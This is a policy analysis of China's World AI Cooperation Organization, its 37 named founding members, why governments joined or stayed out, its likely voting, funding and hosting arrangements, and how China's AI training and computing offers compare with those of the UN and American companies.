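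The UN's slowness is a more serious problem than its lack of binding power. The cybercrime treaty took five years to negotiate, and the Panel warns that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. The UN could not impose a treaty on the United States or China, but neither could WAICO or the Western-led bodies. The UN's advantage is that both countries are already members. It is unclear whether a UN body could check that they kept an agreement, and the current mandates do not cover such checks.

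### Organizing without a great power

Another reason for developing countries to want a body of their own is that they can be ignored at the UN, even though they can rarely be outvoted there. They could also bargain with AI suppliers as a group, but a great power that led the group would have an interest in which supplier they chose.

The closest thing developing countries have to a body that no great power leads is the Group of 77, a UN negotiating bloc that now has 134 members. It usually speaks as "the Group of 77 and China", which shows how hard it is to separate developing countries' diplomacy from China's. Oweke's account of the talks on the Panel also shows that the bloc can't rely on its size to get its way. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in the Panel's administration and a larger part in nominating its experts. Rich countries firmly resisted any channel for government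 influence, and the resolution, which needed consensus, mostly followed their view.

Several other groups have taken up AI, and they differ greatly in how independent they are.

| Initiative | Who takes part | Role of the great powers | What it provides on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS statement, July 2025 | Large emerging economies | China and Russia are founding members | Shared principles |
| SCO declaration, September 2025 | Ten states, mostly in Asia | China and Russia are founding members | Political support for cooperation |
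| African Union strategy, 2024 | 55 African states | None are members | A plan for national policies, skills and investment |
| India's AI summit, February 2026 | States that India invited | The United States and China attended as guests | A non-binding declaration |
| Digital Cooperation Organization | 16 states, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia | None are members | A permanent secretariat for the digital economy, including AI |

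The BRICS leaders adopted their statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025. It calls for governance that serves developing countries and respects national sovereignty, but it puts the UN at the centre and creates no institution. The statement therefore supports the case for the UN more than the case for a separate Global South body. China signed the statement and proposed WAICO less than three weeks later.

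The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) is a security and economic group that includes China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran and much of Central Asia. In September 2025, its leaders adopted a declaration in Tianjin that supports the equal right of all countries to develop and use AI. China had put the same principle in its own initiative two years earlier. At the Tianjin meetings, China also launched the Global Governance Initiative that Guterres welcomed.

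BRICS and the SCO are poor examples of organizing without a great power because China and Russia belong to both. The two countries have vetoes on the UN Security Council, and China sells the AI that other members might want to bargain over. Both groups work by consensus, so either China or Russia can block a joint position. Consensus also protects the other members. For years, India has declined to join the SCO's endorsements of the Belt and Road Initiative, and the other members have had to leave India's name out of that passage.

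The African Union is the best example of independence, since no outside power has a vote in it. Its Continental AI Strategy, which African ministers endorsed in July 2024, encourages governments to write national policies, train people, attract investment and guard against harm, with African languages and priorities in mind. But outside donors pay for much of the African Union's programme work, and members do not have to follow the strategy. At least thirteen of the 55 members had signed the WAICO agreement by August 2026, so these governments evidently do not think that a continental plan meets all their needs.

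India showed that a developing country can bring the rivals together. Both the United States and China signed the declaration of its February 2026 summit, which was the first of the AI summits to be held in the Global South. But the summits move from host to host, so India gained no lasting institution from hosting. India is also an awkward leader for a movement that avoids taking sides, because it joined the American-led Pax Silica the same week and hopes to become a great power itself.

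The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) is the closest of the five to WAICO in form. Saudi Arabia and four other states founded it in 2020. It is based in Riyadh and now has 16 members, including Nigeria, Bangladesh and Greece. It shows that developing countries could create a permanent technology organization without China. However, it covers the digital economy in general, and Saudi Arabia is both its host and its richest member. Smaller members could end up under Saudi leadership instead of Chinese or American leadership, though Saudi Arabia, as a regional power, is much less able than China or the United States to cut them off from AI.

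### Designs for a new institution

In 2020 the media scholar Ulises Mejias made a more ambitious proposal, a Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, named after the Cold War movement of states that joined neither bloc. Its members would be poorer countries, civil-society groups and communities that reject both American and Chinese corporate control of data and develop alternatives together. Including civil society would address one weakness of WAICO, which admits only states. But the proposal is closer to a political movement than to an organization with a budget and voting rules, and refusing the main suppliers would hurt a country that has no substitute.

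The African Development Bank offers a more practical model. Its African members hold about 60% of the votes, and outside members, including the United States and China, share the rest. An AI fund with the same structure could accept money from both countries without letting either control it, and developing countries could decide together which chips and models to buy. It would be hard to persuade either country to pay for an institution that might spend the money on the other's products.

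Guterres's Global Fund for AI could take this form if UN members agreed to create it. Earlier in 2026 he suggested a target of $3 billion, which is less than Brazil alone plans to spend on AI over four years. In a declaration from a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments called for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. Both figures are goals, and governments would still have to find the money.

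### Money and computing power

The shortage of computing power is harder to solve than the shortage of money because a few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips. India's government offers researchers and start-ups subsidized access to more than 30,000 AI chips, far more than most developing countries could assemble, but many come from Nvidia, an American company. A fund that bought chips for forty countries would have to use the same suppliers, and its purchases from American companies would be subject to US export controls.

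Defenders of a Global South body reply that its members do not need to build the world's best models. A health ministry may need only a modest model that works in local languages, and it can adapt one that others have released. In February 2026, Chile's national AI centre and partners across Latin America presented Latam-GPT, a model for the region's languages and culture that they built by adapting Meta's Llama. The project cost a tiny fraction of what a leading model costs.

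It still began with an American model, just as Uganda's Sunflower began with a Chinese one. By cooperating, developing countries can spread their dependence over several suppliers and get better terms, but they cannot end it soon. Cooperation also gives them little control over the dangers that the Scientific Panel described in September. The companies that build the most capable systems are mostly in the United States and China, and no African or Latin American body can require them to test a model or delay its release.

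## Who has joined, who has not, and why

Public lists identify 37 of WAICO's 38 founding members. Most are developing countries that already worked closely with China, though a few also belong to Western-led bodies. Most of the developing world has not signed.

### The members

SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, gives the fullest list of signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The list separates the states that signed at the ceremony from those that signed two weeks later.

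| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 15 |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
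| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | 4 |
| Total | 29 | 8 | 37 |

Press counts differ slightly from this list. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela and adds 10 African and 12 Asian countries. That totals 28 because it omits Nicaragua. The Asian figure is correct only if Russia counts as European, as it does in the table, but SESEC puts Russia in Asia.

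*Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) gives the correct total of 29 countries but names only 28, leaving out Pakistan. Pakistan did sign, and its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, did so in person, according to Aaj News' *Pakistan becomes founding member of global AI cooperation body*. The eight later names match those in the notice from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

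The 38th member is unconfirmed. It had signed by 19 August, when *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* cited a total of 38 from the South China Morning Post. China's foreign ministry gave the same total in November without naming the members. The unconfirmed member could be one of the states described below as absent, although a signature by India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates would almost certainly have been widely reported.

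### Size, income and ties to China

UN estimates put the 37 states' share of the world's population at about 40%. SESEC cites a more generous Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's population and territory. China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the 37 states' population, and the other 36 together have less than a quarter of the world's population.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 original signatories as countries of the Global South. So does CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments from a Slovak think tank. The label is a poor fit for Belarus, Serbia and especially Russia, which belonged to the G8 group of leading industrial countries until 2014. It describes the signatories' incomes more accurately, since only Brunei, Oman and Russia were high-income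 countries in the World Bank's 2025 classification. The others range from Malaysia and Kazakhstan to Mozambique, Sudan and Togo, which are among the world's poorest.

Few of the members have much AI to share. Starr cites an index of countries' AI capacity by the British publisher Tortoise Media, in which only four of the original signatories rank in the top 30: China (2nd), Malaysia (24th), Brazil (25th) and Russia (29th). China would therefore be the dominant supplier on WAICO's planned platform for matching supply with demand, at least at first.

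Most of the signatories already had institutional ties to China. All ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation except India have signed. Seven of the ten countries that were full members of BRICS in 2025 have also signed; Egypt, India and the United Arab Emirates have not. In Southeast Asia, seven of the eleven members of the regional association, ASEAN, have signed, but the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Timor-Leste have not.

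Most governments in the Global South have so far not accepted China's offer to join WAICO. At least 96 of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, remain outside it. The list of founding members does not include Nigeria, Egypt, Bangladesh, Mexico, Argentina or any Pacific island state.

Chatham House, citing a private conversation with a Chinese official, reports that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mainly by adding countries from the Global South. China has many governments to approach. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) says that official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended the July conference.

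### Three predictions about the membership

In June, a month before the ceremony, Guey and colleagues made three predictions to test their view that WAICO would anchor a second, development-oriented group in AI governance. These predictions can be checked against the list of members.

As predicted, the organization's members are mostly developing countries that are largely absent from the Western-led bodies. Only three of the 37 named members are high-income countries, compared with about a third of all UN members, and none belongs to the OECD. This was easy to predict, because China had aimed its offer at developing countries from the start.

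The evidence also supports their second prediction, that WAICO would impose no values test or other political condition on members. SESEC, whose account cites a published copy of the founding agreement, reports that any state can join. The members include democracies such as Brazil and South Africa, one-party states such as Cuba, Laos and Vietnam, and Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021. Several members would fail any serious test of democracy or human rights.

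The list does not rule out unwritten conditions for joining. All 37 countries on it recognize the government in Beijing and not the one in Taipei, but so do nearly all other countries, so this does not show whether China would turn away a country that recognized Taiwan. An application from a government on bad terms with China would be a better test of whether any country can join.

Guey and colleagues also predicted little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), the values-based body that is now part of the OECD's AI work. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, three of WAICO's named members, also belong to GPAI.

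Three states are 8% of WAICO's named members and 7% of the 44 members that GPAI had when it merged. Guey and colleagues did not say how much overlap would count as "little", so a comparison with chance is useful. If 37 countries joined WAICO at random from the UN's 193 members, the expected number that also belonged to GPAI would be

37 × 44 / 193 ≈ 8.4

The actual overlap is well below that, so the prediction holds. It would still hold if the unnamed 38th member belonged to GPAI, or if Malaysia, which reportedly has a pending invitation, joined GPAI.

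Guey and colleagues' explanation for this prediction is less convincing. They expected a low overlap to show that states had sorted themselves onto "opposite sides of the field". But nearly all of GPAI's members are OECD countries, and no OECD country has joined WAICO, so the low overlap mostly reflects the first finding, that rich Western countries stayed out. Only six countries outside the OECD belonged to GPAI before the merger: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Three of them have signed WAICO's agreement, and Singapore is considering an invitation. GPAI membership has therefore not kept governments out of WAICO among the members it had a realistic chance of attracting.

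A wider check of Western-led bodies gives a similar picture.

| Western-led body | Named WAICO members that belong to it or have signed its treaty |
|---|---|
| OECD | None |
| Global Partnership on AI | Brazil, Senegal, Serbia |
| Network of safety institutes | Kenya |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Georgia |
| Pax Silica | Kazakhstan |

Six of the 37 have a formal place in one of these bodies. They include the largest economy in Latin America and the only African government in the network that tests advanced AI.

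### Why governments signed

Indonesia has explained its decision more fully than most. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister who signed for Indonesia, said WAICO is "not necessarily at odds" with the American-led Pax Silica because the two have different priorities, according to Starr. Angga Raka Prabowo, a deputy minister for communications and digital affairs, described WAICO as part of global AI governance and "equitable technology transfer". The government also said joining fits its four-year AI roadmap and the ethical guidelines it was completing.

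These statements suggest that Indonesia wants technology and a say in the rules, and does not see itself as choosing sides. Its membership in BRICS and its application to join the OECD support that reading. But Airlangga had a reason to play down any conflict with Washington, so his remark is better evidence of the position Indonesia wants than of whether it can maintain it.

Brazil says it does not want to depend on any single technological model, and its record is consistent with that. It belongs to both GPAI and BRICS, and it joins Chinese projects selectively, having stayed out of the Belt and Road Initiative. Signing WAICO's agreement did not require it to leave any other group.

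Russia has a more commercial motive. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that Russia is one of the few countries with its own large language models, and that active membership would help it promote Russian AI abroad. That makes Russia a potential but weak competitor to China inside WAICO. Other members might still welcome a second supplier.

Belarus was the most openly political. Its foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, called China's idea "extremely necessary" and accused the West of seeking a monopoly on advanced AI, according to *Development under control*, an article in the Belarusian state outlet SB News. President Lukashenko has also said that Belarus refuses to copy foreign technologies and rules blindly, which, taken literally, would apply to Chinese systems too. The communications minister, Kirill Zalessky, gave a more practical reason, saying membership would let Belarus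 help shape the international agenda and take part in joint projects.

Several governments seem to have treated the agreement mainly as technology policy. Uzbekistan's digital technologies minister signed it (Government of Uzbekistan, *Uzbekistan Becomes a Founding Member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Ethiopia sent its innovation minister, whose ministry presented membership as part of the country's growing commitment to AI (Addamah, *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*, 2026). An undersecretary responsible for communications and information technology represented Oman (Ameerudheen, *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body*, 2026).

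Other signatures seem to have involved little planning. The Lesotho Tribune's *Lesotho joins WAICO as founding member* (2026) reported four days after the ceremony that WAICO had announced no projects in Lesotho and that the country's government had not said what would come next. The Chinese embassy had issued a note of congratulations. Signing may have seemed to a small country like an easy way to please an important partner and keep the option of working with WAICO later.

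### Serbia, Vietnam, Kenya and South Africa

Serbia's signature alarmed some Western observers. In CEIAS's collection, Michael Caster, who leads work on China at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, called it a "wake-up call". He argued that a European state had given early legitimacy to an organization that he thinks will normalize China's alternative to rights-based governance, and he urged Europe to watch which states followed. Georgia had signed four days before CEIAS published his comment.

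Caster is concerned about the effect of Serbia's decision and does not claim to know the reasons for it. Serbia's recent history suggests that it is collecting partners. It is a candidate for EU membership and hosted a GPAI summit in Belgrade in December 2024, but its free-trade agreement with China also took effect that year. EU members have a practical reason to watch Serbia, since a country that joins the EU must apply the EU AI Act. Nothing in the official summaries of WAICO's agreement would prevent Serbia from applying the Act.

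Vietnam's reasons also have to be inferred. It missed the July ceremony and signed two weeks later through a chargé d'affaires, a diplomat standing in for an ambassador. Vietnam has long tried to stay on good terms with both China and the United States, and in 2023 it raised its relations with the United States to the same formal level as its relations with China. Joining WAICO late and quietly would fit that policy, although the government may simply have needed more time to approve the text.

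Kenya and South Africa signed on 16 July. Kenya is the more surprising signatory because it already works with American, British and Japanese officials in the network of AI safety institutes. It can now learn about AI testing through that network and seek training and technology through the Shanghai organization. South Africa, a BRICS member, probably risked less by signing because its relations with Washington were already poor. The United States had boycotted the G20 summit that South Africa hosted in November 2025.

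Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks governments are drawn to WAICO by the chance to get AI capabilities, and because China may look like the more predictable partner when American policy on access to AI changes quickly. SB News, a Belarusian state newspaper, gives her view some support by complaining that the United States barred foreigners in June from using Anthropic's most powerful models, but it would probably have praised China anyway. Indonesia's talk of technology transfer supports her first reason better than any government's statement supports her second.

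### States that have not signed

India is the most important country that has not joined. It is the largest developing country, with more than 1.4 billion people, and competes with China for leadership of the Global South. It is willing to join organizations with China, since both belong to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. But India can block joint positions in those groups, and it has no assurance that it could do so in WAICO. The most likely reasons for its absence are therefore its rivalry with China and its existing membership of Pax Silica, which gives it a good alternative, though it may also be waiting to see WAICO's rules.

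The United Arab Emirates has also joined Pax Silica, according to Starr, and is not on WAICO's list. Saudi Arabia was on neither list in July. Both countries are building very large data centres with American chips, for which they need US export licences, so joining a Chinese-led organization could harm them more than it would harm Zambia or Laos. This is a guess about their motives, but it fits with the decision of Oman, a Gulf state with much smaller AI ambitions, to sign.

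Saudi Arabia also has its own organization to promote, the Digital Cooperation Organization in Riyadh. Ajel News' *Digital Cooperation Organization expands with new member states* reports that its council has approved eight more countries for full membership, which would take it from 16 members to 24 once they complete the formalities. Three of the eight, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Zambia, have signed WAICO's agreement. Tajikistan, another signatory, is to become an associate member, and Oman and Pakistan already belong to both organizations. Saudi Arabia can therefore work with much of WAICO's membership through the Riyadh organization without joining WAICO.

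Singapore could contribute more to WAICO than any other undecided state. It ranks third in the Tortoise index, just behind China, and belongs to GPAI, Pax Silica and the network of safety institutes. If it signed, it would be WAICO's first member besides China with strong expertise in both building and testing AI. Under the draft American letter on Pax Silica membership, Singapore would have to choose between Pax Silica and WAICO rather than belong to both.

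Thailand is not on the list of members, although its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the opening of the July conference. He praised China's role in AI and said that Thailand was ready to work with China and other countries on well-governed AI, according to Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

Governments such as Thailand and Singapore may be able to take part without becoming full members. SESEC reports that WAICO's decision-making body, the Council, can grant observer status to any non-member state. An observer could follow the work and send experts without counting as a member, although Washington might not accept the distinction.

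### Signatures and loyalty

Joining WAICO is a poor guide to how a government will act on other questions. In November, Zambia abstained on Russia's UN resolution about AI governance, even though both countries had joined WAICO four months earlier. Blablová expects WAICO to give China "a standing constituency" for its positions at the UN. China may build one over time, but Zambia's abstention shows that joining WAICO does not automatically make a country part of it.

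Countries that stay out of WAICO are not necessarily hostile to China either. Developers in Uganda and Singapore have built on Alibaba's Qwen models, although neither country is on WAICO's member list, and Thailand's prime minister publicly endorsed China more warmly than some members did.

Signing requires little of governments while WAICO has no known budget and its agreement is not known to be in force. Their commitment will be clearer when membership requires more, such as paying contributions, adopting a common standard or giving up a partnership with the other side. Kazakhstan may be the first to face that last choice. It joined the American partnership, Pax Silica, in June and signed WAICO's agreement in July, and no other named WAICO member belongs to Pax Silica. If Washington sends its letter, Kazakhstan would have to leave one of the two groups, negotiate an exception or risk being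 expelled from Pax Silica.

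## Who would control the organization and what it could deliver

Supporters expect WAICO to serve all its members, and critics expect it to carry out Chinese policy. Who is right will depend mostly on how members vote, who pays, who runs the secretariat and what powers China keeps as host. Little is public about these arrangements yet, but outsiders will be able to check each one once the organization opens.

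### Votes

An organization can require unanimity, let a majority decide with one vote per state, or give some states more votes than others. After the Second World War, about 45% of organizations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, an informal review by the research group Forethought. Unanimity reassures states that fear being outvoted, but it slows decisions. Weighted votes attract powerful states but put weaker ones at risk. The review also cites a study of about 300 organizations in which the founders' level of democracy had no significant effect on the voting rule, so WAICO's many authoritarian members are a poor guide to which rule it will use.

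The organization's principle of "sovereign equality" suggests one vote per state or consensus. If each of the 38 members had one vote, China would hold 2.6% of the votes and would need 19 other states for a majority. Consensus would give China and every other member, including Lesotho, a veto. Either rule would support the view that the organization serves all its members. Votes weighted by contributions, or a permanent Chinese seat on a small executive board, would support its critics.

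Formal votes are rare even at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, so WAICO's written voting rule will not settle who controls the organization. A Council decision adopted over Chinese objections would be better evidence.

China may have reasons to give up some control. Forethought describes a similar bargain at Intelsat, the satellite communications organization that the United States helped found in the 1960s. The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted the prestige of an international organization and gave up some control to get it. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so Washington had a veto but also needed some European support. If a decision was deadlocked for 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which Washington could find without Europe. China likewise already has its own models and training programmes. It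 mainly gains legitimacy from WAICO, and the organization's members could withhold that legitimacy.

### Money

If all members pay by a fixed formula, the secretariat can plan its work without asking any one of them for favours. It has much less freedom if it depends on voluntary contributions from its host country.

The UN divides its regular budget mainly by national income, and China's share for 2025 to 2027 is about 20%. If WAICO's 37 named members used the same formula, China would still pay roughly three-quarters of the budget, because no other member has an economy of comparable size. If votes were proportional to contributions, China could pass ordinary decisions alone. The members could cap the largest share, as the UN does at 22%, but a low cap would move most of the cost to countries that joined to receive help.

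Signs that WAICO is independent of China would include a published budget that the members approve, money from several governments or development banks, and contracts that non-Chinese companies can win. If China instead paid for projects one at a time and reserved the contracts for Chinese companies, WAICO would be closer to a Chinese aid agency with foreign members.

China has announced no budget, but its officials already describe the organization as part of a national programme. On 8 September the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning presented the founding of WAICO as part of how China is carrying out its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, according to Legal Daily's *外交部介绍中方举办新一期人工智能能力建设研讨班情况* (2026). In October China published a progress report that uses WAICO as an example of the plan's results, according to People's Daily Online's *2026全球治理论坛（雄安）发布〈人工智能能力建设普惠计划〉进展报告* (2026). This is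 only mild evidence for the critics, because any government would claim credit for an organization it had proposed.

### The head and the staff

The head of an organization usually hires its staff, drafts its budget and decides what reaches the members for discussion. WAICO has no publicly announced head. How the head is chosen would be better evidence of who controls WAICO than the head's nationality. A Chinese head would not prove Chinese control, just as having only American presidents does not prove that Washington dictates every World Bank loan. An open competition, a fixed term and a vote by the members would make the head answerable to them. A serving official put forward by Beijing would have less independence.

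The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government, and WAICO could adopt the same rule. Officials on loan from Chinese ministries would find it hard to follow, because those ministries would still pay and promote them.

In early November China's National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the Chinese economy, said it was working to bring WAICO into operation, according to Guangming Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026). DigiChina reported that the commission also published a plan for international cooperation on AI development at the July conference. The commission's main job is China's own growth, so members may reasonably ask whether it will hand the work over to an international secretariat.

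### The host

The host's powers come mostly from its control of the border and of local law. A headquarters agreement normally limits these powers by guaranteeing visas for delegates, immunity for staff for their official acts, and protection for the organization's files and communications. Such guarantees can fail in any host country. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva to hear him.

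Basing WAICO in Shanghai creates two further problems. China blocks many foreign websites, and the leading American AI companies do not offer their models there. WAICO's staff would need special access to those sites and models to compare Chinese and American systems for a member. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese citizens and organizations to support state intelligence work, so anything members tell Chinese employees in confidence would need clear protection.

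A published headquarters agreement that dealt with these problems would count strongly in WAICO's favour, as would visas for critics and for officials from governments in dispute with China. A regional office in Kazakhstan, which Tokayev has offered to host, would help a little by placing some staff under another country's law.

### Two earlier Chinese initiatives

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in Beijing and the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed) in Hong Kong both began as Chinese proposals.

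| | AIIB | IOMed | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty signed | June 2015 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
| Treaty in force | December 2015 | August 2025 | Not known to be in force |
| Opened | January 2016 | October 2025 | Not open by November 2026 |
| First signatories | 57 by the end of 2015 | 33 at the ceremony | 29 at the ceremony |
| First head | Jin Liqun, a former Chinese vice-minister of finance | Teresa Cheng, a former Hong Kong justice secretary | None announced |
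| G7 countries that joined | Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Italy | None | None |

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank has a much longer record. China holds about 26.5% of its votes. Ordinary loans need a simple majority, so China can neither approve nor block one alone. The most important decisions, including electing or removing the president, raising new capital and amending the charter, need the support of two-thirds of the members, holding at least three-quarters of the votes. The other members together hold only about 73.5%, so China can veto these decisions. Chinese officials said in 2015 that new members would dilute China's share, but the bank has since grown to about 110 members and China still has its veto.

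Britain applied to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank on 12 March 2015, and France, Germany and Italy followed within days. Australia and South Korea also joined, while the United States and Japan stayed out. The Europeans got a charter much like those of older development banks, drafted with the help of Natalie Lichtenstein, an American lawyer who had spent most of her career at the World Bank. But the Europeans' voting shares were small. Forethought puts Britain's at about 3% and the Netherlands' at about 1%.

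The bank had approved more than $60 billion for over 300 projects by mid-2025. India is its largest borrower, and the bank kept lending there after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their border in 2020. In March 2022 it suspended its work in Russia and Belarus because of the war in Ukraine, although China did not join Western sanctions. Both decisions suggest that the bank does not simply follow Chinese foreign policy.

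Bob Pickard, the bank's Canadian head of communications, disagreed. He resigned in June 2023 and said that members of the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank and acted like an internal secret police. Canada suspended its dealings with the bank while it investigated. The bank called his comments "baseless and disappointing" and reported the following month that an internal review had found no evidence to support them. Because the bank was reviewing itself, the finding does not settle the dispute. Both accounts could be partly true, since party members could have strongly influenced appointments and office life while the bank's directors still approved loans on commercial grounds.

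WAICO lacks much of what restrains the AIIB. The bank borrows on international markets and needs a high credit rating, so it had a strong financial reason to stop lending to Russia whatever its president wanted. It also has large Western shareholders who read its accounts. WAICO may never lend money, and rating agencies will not assess its training courses. But a country could leave a WAICO course or stop using a free model fairly easily, whereas a country that borrows from the bank for a power station must repay the loan for decades.

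IOMed resembles WAICO more closely. Its founding members were mostly developing countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Belarus and Cuba, all of which later signed WAICO's agreement. IOMed offers to mediate disputes between states, between a state and a foreign investor, or between companies, but only if both sides agree. Its convention needed three ratifications and came into force three months after it was signed. The organization opened less than two months later, when around 37 states had signed but fewer than ten had ratified.

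The International Organization for Mediation (IOMed) opened 143 days after its founding agreement was signed. At the same speed, WAICO would open on 6 December 2026, but it would be unfair to hold it to that date. IOMed had a preparatory office in Hong Kong from early 2023, more than two years before its agreement was signed, while WAICO's founders signed theirs less than a year after the public proposal.

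IOMed opened quickly, but it is not publicly known to have settled a major dispute between states. That is weak evidence about its quality, because mediation is usually confidential and takes time. WAICO's results should be easier to see, since it could publish the number of people it trained or the computing power it supplied. The comparison is also weaker on control, because a party that distrusts a mediator can refuse the case, while a health ministry that has built its services around a WAICO platform could not leave as easily.

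### What China has supplied so far

China's largest official promise is the 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years that Xi announced in July. That is 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each developing country in the Group of 77. China held the first workshop under the pledge at Peking University from 7 to 12 September. A workshop held before the pledge, in October 2025, had 38 participants. At that size, China would need about 26 workshops a year. China has also expanded AI training for Southeast Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries in 2026, according to the Belt and Road News Network, a Chinese state media site.

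Huawei signed an agreement with Peru's government to train 20,000 young people, according to Yao and colleagues. Chinese institutions have also helped Colombia train a first group of 125 teachers to use AI. Neither country is a named member of WAICO.

The best-documented public service is Mazu, a system from China's weather agency that warns of storms, floods and other hazards. By April 2026 the agency had installed it in seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, and more than 40 used it through the cloud. Fortune (2026) reported that in July Xi promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI weather-warning tool. If he meant Mazu, some of those countries may already have been using it.

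The regional AI centres that Xi promised in July will include one with the League of Arab States, according to Yicai's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). These centres might do similar work to a joint centre with Laos, which is building computing capacity and a Lao-language model called LaoAI, released in September 2025.

Computing has come mostly from companies that expect to profit from it. Tencent plans to invest more than $150 million in cloud services in Saudi Arabia, and Alibaba has opened a second data centre in Dubai. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United Arab Emirates is a named member of WAICO. In Cambodia, which is a member, a local company used Huawei's technology to build a cloud for the government and banks. Yao and colleagues describe all this as part of China's supply of "public goods", along with an AI model that China's State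 Grid uses on its own power lines in Brazil. The term poorly describes investments that companies make for profit, though the host countries may still benefit.

Open models fit it much better. Alibaba had released more than 400 Qwen models by February 2026, and other developers had made over 200,000 versions of them. Malaysia's NurAI, which advises on Islamic law and finance, uses Chinese open models. These models reached far more people than the workshops did.

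The October progress report names some of the weaknesses that critics do. It treats access to technology as only a starting point and says that no single course or project can close the gap. It also finds that developing countries now want industry, skilled people, data in their own languages and a larger role in writing the rules. People's Daily Online's account describes selected successes but gives no totals for money spent or people trained, so it is hard to tell how much the programme has achieved beyond these examples.

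### What others offer the same countries

| Provider | Offer | Scale | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Training and seminars | 5,000 places over five years | First workshop in September 2026 |
| Huawei | Training in Peru | 20,000 young people | Agreement signed |
| Microsoft | Cloud, AI services and training in Indonesia | $1.7 billion; 840,000 people | Data centres opened in 2025 |
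| Microsoft | Cloud, AI services and training in Malaysia | $2.2 billion; 200,000 people | Data centres opened in 2025 |
| Britain, Canada and partners | Research and policy help, starting in Africa | £80 million | Announced in 2023 |
| G20 under South Africa | AI innovation centres in Africa | Five centres | Planned in 2025 |
| United Nations | Network of training centres | More than 20 countries have nominated centres | Network being set up |
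| United Nations | Global Fund for AI | Target of $3 billion | Proposal only |

On paper, Microsoft's offer to Indonesia alone is far larger than the Chinese government's offer to the whole developing world. The numbers are not directly comparable, because most of Microsoft's trainees take short or online courses and it runs its data centres for profit. A week at Peking University may help a senior official writing her country's AI law more than such a course would. But the comparison shows that WAICO's members already have a large American supplier, and that companies on both sides provide more than governments do.

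The UN's offer is not tied to any one supplier, but its $3 billion fund is still a proposal. The UN's training network already includes a Chinese founding member, Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), which described the network's progress in *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time*. An African group of about 40 institutions that took part in the centre's July forum has trained teachers from 11 countries. At the same forum, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said AI-related investment worldwide had approached $1 trillion this year, so the UN fund's target is about 0.3% of that amount.

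WAICO could add most by buying computing power for its poorest members, or letting them share it, because all these offers are weak in that area. Companies build data centres where customers can pay, which usually excludes countries like Lesotho and Togo, and the UN has little computing power to give.

### The limits that American chip controls set

Computing is also what China will find hardest to supply. American export controls keep the best American chips from Chinese companies and restrict the foreign equipment that Chinese factories need to make equivalents. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. He had a reason to present the controls as effective, and Chinese output has grown since. Even so, Chinese AI companies want more chips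 than they can get, and sending chips to WAICO members leaves fewer for them.

At the July conference, Xi criticized "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI, according to Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026). US security restrictions affect buyers of Chinese technology as well as China. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere could break American export rules. A few days later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on those chips, and the government distanced itself from the project within about a day. The company involved, Skyvast, now runs AI services on Chinese chips, using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Yao and colleagues. Malaysia therefore got some Chinese computing, but its government first had to consider how the United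 States might react.

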